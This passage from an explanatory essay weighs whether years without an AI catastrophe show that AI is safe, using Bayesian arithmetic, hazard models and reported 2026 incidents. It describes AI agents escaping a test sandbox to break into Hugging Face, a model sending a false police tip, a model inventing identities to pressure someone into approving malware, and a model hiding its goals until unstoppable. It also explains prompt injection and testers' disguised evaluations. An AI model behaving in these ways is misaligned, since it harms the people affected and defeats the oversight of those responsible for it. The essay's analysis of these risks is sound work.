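The IMF also runs stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in an imagined crisis. They avoid some of the problems of relying on a short history, because analysts can choose a shock that hasn't happened in recent years. In the 2026 test, which combined an AI slump with trouble in bond markets, most banks kept enough capital. Banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets came out weak, up from 18% in the 2025 test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. But the results depend on the scenario. A stress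 test in 2006 that left out a nationwide fall in house prices could have passed banks that were about to fail.

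## Years of AI deployment without a catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Hundreds of millions of people have since used language models, AI systems that write text and code. As of early December 2026, investigators had attributed no known mass-casualty event or irreversible disaster to a language model. Some people think this shows the warnings about AI were exaggerated. Others think the systems were too weak for four years without a catastrophe to show much.

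### What the record leaves out

The years without a catastrophe have still included harm. In October 2026 the family of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and that she died as a result (Vedomosti, *ChatGPT убил девушку*, 2026).

Terrorists use language models too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. They described using AI to make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and try new tactics. According to the article, such cases have not yet amounted to a mass-casualty attack. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study from the Belfer Center at Harvard, also treats the first major attack as still to come. But if AI made fifty ordinary attacks slightly deadlier,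 many people could die without any single attack being large enough to count as a catastrophe.

It can also be hard to tell whether AI played a part in an incident. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, a tool that lets AI agents carry out several stages of a cyberattack. An agent is a language model that can act on a computer, for example by running programs or visiting websites. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the attackers in one campaign stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in South Korea. Around the same time, a series of failures grounded flights across the United States and disrupted large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that officials had not linked any of these failures to ARTEX or to AI, though the full causes of some were still unclear.

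In October, hackers turned up the heat in refrigerators at French shops and food businesses and started at least 15 fires. French officials blamed an Iranian unit, and any role for AI is speculation, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

The record covers two main dangers. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or an AI system could cause one by acting outside human control. Four years without a catastrophe may be much better evidence about one of these dangers than about the other.

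### Reasons to count the quiet years

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, appeals to the record to answer two 2025 publications that predict disaster from superintelligent AI, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the argument he disputes, AI improves itself faster and faster, becomes far more capable than people, and then pursues goals that are fatal to them. El Louadi argues that none of this has happened in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the first step, and that this "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

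El Louadi adds evidence about how AI was developing. People designed every major advance between 2023 and 2025, and performance improved smoothly as developers used more computing power. Annual research spending grew roughly fivefold from 2020 to 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The exam figures are weak evidence because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. He also writes that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but gives no figures.

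Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for calm in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through important work over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Before anyone trusts a system with consequential decisions, it will have to perform reliably in less critical settings, and one that badly misinterprets its instructions will fail there. On this view, each year of use without a catastrophe is a test the systems have passed, and the tests get harder as people give them more to do.

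AI developers make a related case for releasing their systems gradually. OpenAI has argued that society learns more from a series of steadily stronger systems than from suddenly encountering a very powerful one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that progress will be approximately continuous, meaning that abilities won't increase sharply without a similar increase in computing power or research effort. If so, problems should first appear in mild form, and developers can fix them before the next system arrives.

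### Were the early systems capable of a catastrophe?

El Louadi is right that years without a catastrophe should lower our estimate of the danger. How much they should lower it depends on how likely we were to have seen one by now if the danger is real.

For most of the sixty years since Good wrote, no computer could do research on AI, so those years barely tested his idea. The predictions from 2025 have had little time to be tested. Suppose someone was certain in January 2025 that AI would cause a catastrophe within ten years, and thought every month equally likely. Their prediction would imply an 80% chance of no catastrophe by the end of 2026. Two years without one would therefore favour "no catastrophe" over this prediction by only 1.25 to 1. If they had thought a catastrophe more likely towards the end of the decade, the ratio would be even closer to 1.

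The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, found that AI systems at the time lacked the combination of abilities they would need to escape human control. This was good news about those systems, but it also means that the years before the report provide almost no evidence about whether more capable systems would be safe. A system that can't escape control will have a clean record whether or not it would do harm if it could.

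El Louadi agrees that the systems were limited, describing them as narrow and lacking the properties that would make a catastrophe plausible. He and Bengio start from much the same fact but draw opposite conclusions. The systems' limits are some evidence that dangerous abilities take a long time to arrive, so El Louadi can fairly lower his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in the next few years. They aren't evidence about what would happen once those abilities arrived.

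In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio points to how quickly AI's abilities have been improving and argues that nobody yet knows how to make a system more capable than people behave as its developers intend. Someone could accept both points and still think the danger is small, because developers might find a way in time. But years without a catastrophe from weaker systems are not evidence against either point.

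The record is better evidence about misuse. Former Boko Haram members say the group has used AI since 2023, so people with violent aims have had several years to try misusing it. That is evidence against the idea that the chatbots of 2023 made mass murder easy, but it is weaker evidence about today's systems. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked for them.

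### How much four years are worth

The value of the record depends on how the hazard has changed since 2022. Present-level months measure this effect by weighting each past month by its hazard relative to today's. The last column gives the chance that the whole record would be clean if today's hazard were 1% a month.

| How the hazard has changed | Present-level months | Chance of a clean record |
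|---|---|---|
| Halved every year | 260 | 7% |
| Stayed the same | 48 | 62% |
| Doubled every year | 16 | 85% |
| Doubled every six months | 8.6 | 92% |
| Doubled every four months | 5.8 | 94% |

If the hazard doubled every four months, the 48-month record would provide about as much evidence as six months without a catastrophe at today's hazard, and half of that evidence would come from the last four months. Someone who initially thought a current hazard of 1% a month and a hazard of zero were equally likely would still give the 1% figure a probability of 49% after seeing the record. If safeguards had instead halved the hazard every year, the same record would be strong evidence against a current hazard of 1% a month, because the earlier years would have been much more dangerous.

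No one has shown that the hazard follows any measure of AI's abilities. The computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but a model trained with twice as much isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. It may follow instructions better, and its developer may test it more carefully. The number of users, the number of agents and the permissions people give them could all matter more than computing power. So the first row of the table is as much a guess as the last.

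The prior used earlier for the chemical plant, with a = 1 and b = 0, would be a poor choice here. It would give a monthly chance of catastrophe of about 2% if the hazard had stayed the same, and about 17% if it had doubled every four months. Both figures come mostly from the one imaginary event in that prior.

### A model in which safety research lowers the hazard

The economist Li Gan tries to include both growing abilities and improving safeguards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies proposals to slow AI development and writes the monthly hazard as

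λ = [h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S)

F is how capable the best model is, and F′ is how fast F is rising. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model that capable in use. The second, k(F)·F′, is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

The period Gan considers starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the main scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. Other forecasters have put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to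 10%.

In this scenario the hazard rises from 0.47% a month to a rate of 1.20 a month, which would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed there. The hazard grows 255-fold, doubling about every nine or ten weeks on average. Safety research doesn't keep up with the growing danger, though without it the final rate would be 5.6 a month.

At the scenario's starting hazard, there would be an 80% chance of going four years without a catastrophe, so the record since 2022 can't rule out that the actual hazard is already that high.

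A clean record within the scenario would also be misleading, because three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. An observer would have a 71% chance of seeing no catastrophe in the first fifteen months. If she had initially considered this scenario and a harmless one equally likely, she would now give the dangerous one a probability of 41%. In the dangerous scenario, the chance of a catastrophe in the remaining three months is 65%, so she should put the overall chance of a catastrophe in those months at 27%.

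Progress in Gan's scenario is continuous in roughly Google DeepMind's sense, because capability never jumps without an increase in computing power or research speed. But capability grows so fast near the end that developers have little time to learn from one model before the next, which makes gradual deployment less safe. Google DeepMind's researchers also acknowledge that progress could accelerate sharply in calendar time if AI begins to speed up AI research.

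The late peak and the productivity of safety research both depend on Gan's choice of curve, which no data support or contradict. Gan treats that productivity as the central unknown. In the model, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 8% if a lab spent a year on safety research before continuing and then put its spare computing power into safety, even if safety research were about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes. A clean record can't show how productive safety research has been so far, because the lack of a catastrophe could be due to good safeguards or to models too weak to need them.

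### Good behaviour under observation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a deeper problem with the record in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with its developers' goals and is capable enough to understand its situation. While it is weak or being watched, its best strategy is to behave well, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off. It would act on its own goals only once nobody could stop it, a change Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

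Under this hypothesis, a dangerous system is just as likely as a safe one to behave well for any length of time, so a long record of good conduct doesn't help tell them apart. Russell's chicken couldn't tell its two farmers apart by their conduct either, although neither farmer changed his behaviour because the chicken was keeping a record.

Bostrom also described how a long record could mislead an industry. Early systems cause accidents, engineers improve them, and after years of this, people conclude that smarter systems are safer. That would be true of every system they had seen, but could be false for the first one smart enough to hide its goals.

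Testers could try to disguise their tests. Suppose a deceptive system recognises nine in ten disguised tests and misbehaves in the rest. It would have only a 4% chance of passing thirty of them, so thirty clean results would favour an honest system by about 24 to 1. If it recognises 99 in 100, its chance of passing rises to 74%, and the ratio falls to about 1.35 to 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. If all the tests share the same giveaway, running more of them adds no evidence.

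Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception of this kind as an engineering problem that developers can work on both before and after release. They have a point, since researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its conduct, and can limit what it can do even if they don't trust it. But these methods provide separate evidence and don't make a record of good conduct any more informative.

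### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In a number of cases in 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems without authorisation, so their record that year was not clean. Most of the examples below come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which draws largely on disclosures by the companies.

| When it happened | When it became public | What happened |
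|---|---|---|
| May | 18 September | Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability |
| 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Agents of unconfirmed origin tried and apparently failed to hack a Canadian government archive |
| 18 June | 24 September | An OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for health statistics, but not into personal data |
| 11–13 July | 21 July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
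| 18 July | 9 October | An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which was marked as spam |
| Summer | 23 October | An Anthropic model invented identities to press a person into approving malware |

The Hugging Face attack was the most serious. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with their usual restrictions turned down, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. The agents found a way out and used stolen passwords and an unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, which also quotes OpenAI as calling the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

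These incidents are precursors, since agents that can enter one company's servers without permission might enter a system where they would do far more damage. People disagree about how close the incidents came to catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called them significant losses of control. He thinks they have so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's technical report described the models' actions as unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the test. Industry critics blame poor security at the companies, according to the Associated Press.

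Russell and OpenAI could both be right. An agent that breaks into a company to get a better test score isn't trying to harm anyone, but it has still ignored the limits of its task. An agent with a more dangerous task might do the same.

Poor security explains part of the pattern. The Google and Meta incidents happened in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular, and Meta blamed a configuration mistake that let its model onto the internet. Poor security doesn't explain the false tip in Philadelphia, which came from a model that Anthropic had set to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It also doesn't explain an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious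 instructions. If so, a safety fix introduced a new fault, as fixes to ordinary software sometimes do.

El Louadi counted the absence of warning signs by November 2025 as evidence for scepticism. If that is right, the 2026 incidents count as evidence against it, to the extent that they are the signs he meant. He might reply that an agent cheating on a test shows ordinary bad engineering, not that the agent has a strategy of its own.

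These incidents are also some evidence against the most extreme version of Bostrom's worry, at least for these models. Systems that hid all misconduct until they were strong enough to win would not have produced a list like this. Later models may be harder to judge. Anthropic found it very difficult to turn its model Mythos 5 away from the malware attempt, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. The company said that its newer models are less likely to act this way. That may well be an improvement, but Bostrom's hypothesis also predicts that visible misconduct will decline as systems get better at noticing that someone is watching.

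### Why a count of incidents doesn't give a rate

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI agent incidents. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, took this as a sign that the problem was much larger than the public had known, but noted that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

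As with the close encounters at National Airport, estimating the probability of catastrophe from a count of incidents requires separate evidence of how likely each incident was to become a catastrophe.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard the companies look. After July they searched their old logs much harder, so the number would have risen even if the agents' behaviour had stayed the same. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000. But the total doesn't show how many of those runs could have reached a real outside system, which is the exposure that matters. Public databases also mix very different events. By September 2026 the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1697, and that incident involved a police officer who used a licence-plate system to track a woman.

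Three of the six cases in the table took more than three months to become public. Such delays matter most if the hazard is growing quickly. If it doubles every four months, about 40% of the record's value would come from the last three months, and many precursors from that period might not be public yet.

### Are AI developers normalizing deviance?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that years without a catastrophe are making AI more dangerous. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), he applies Vaughan's account of NASA to companies that let language models take actions with real consequences. These companies know that models don't always follow instructions and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model obeys them. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax their checks, and in Rehberger's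 view they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection," has written that people commonly let coding agents run without asking for approval, and admits that he does it too. He warned that the longer people do this without serious consequences, the closer they come to a disaster like Challenger.

The danger from AI can grow during years without a catastrophe, mainly because companies may loosen their checks. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and a human reviewer stops nine of every ten attempts. The company has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tasks without harm, so a clean run is only 1.1 times as likely with a harmless agent as with this one. If the company then decides it doesn't need the reviewer, the chance of harm in the next 10,000 tasks rises from 10% to 63%.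 The reviewer's log would have been better evidence. A clean run in which the log also showed no harmful attempts would be about 2.7 times as likely with the harmless agent.

It is less clear whether this has happened at the large AI companies. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before July, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). If a court finds that managers knew of those cases and came to treat them as routine, the situation will closely resemble that of the eroded O-rings. The allegation is so far unproven, and its significance depends heavily on what the state counts as losing control.

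One objection to Rehberger is that Vaughan's term describes a group departing from its own standards, and companies that deploy AI agents often had no settled standard to depart from. They may be learning from experience how much supervision a new tool needs, and that experience would sometimes justify less supervision. The objection is a fair criticism of the term, but it doesn't affect Rehberger's main argument, because a company can misread a clean record whether or not it ever wrote down a standard.

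A stronger reply is that some organisations have recently acted on warning signs before anything worse happened to them, whereas NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings. After the July attack, several American banks limited how long their agents could work and what they could access, and kept passwords out of the agents' reach, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). No bank had been affected by such an incident. In September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had safety concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of caution.

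But it took a widely reported attack to make the banks and OpenAI this cautious, and Rehberger's argument is about what people do when nothing alarming happens. A better test of that argument will be whether the new limits are still in place after a couple of quiet years.

### When the model, the users or the conditions change

Even a long record with one version of an AI service may be weak evidence about the next version. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that any claim about reliability must specify the version, users and conditions it covers. Zhao also worked on the correlated software tests described earlier, and applies the same methods to language models.

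Besides the model itself, the developer of a language-model service can change the standing instructions, the documents the model looks things up in, the filters on its answers, or the rules that decide which model handles a request. Any of these changes can make earlier evidence less relevant. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions only months apart.

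An AI service's failure rate can change with what users ask and how they word it, even when the service itself stays the same. OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's work resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would fail about 13% of the time. With those shares reversed, it would fail about 41% of the time. In one experiment, changing only the format of the questions shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

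Zhao suggests making narrow, testable claims. In one example, a company accepts a customer-service model for billing disputes only if it is 95% confident that serious failures happen in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. By the rule of three, about 120 conversations without a serious failure would be enough, provided they were independent and typical of real use. The claim would lapse if the company changed the model or began serving different customers.

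Zhao separates reliability from safety and security, which need their own analysis of what could go wrong and who might attack. But the conditions under which a claim holds matter at least as much for catastrophes as for reliability. Years of safe use by ordinary customers may not show what a terrorist could do with a model, and a chatbot that only answers questions provides little evidence about an agent with access to a bank's computers.

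Some of a driverless car's safety record can still count as evidence after an update if engineers can show that the update didn't make the car less safe. That is harder to show for a more capable language model, because its new abilities may allow failures that were impossible for the previous model.
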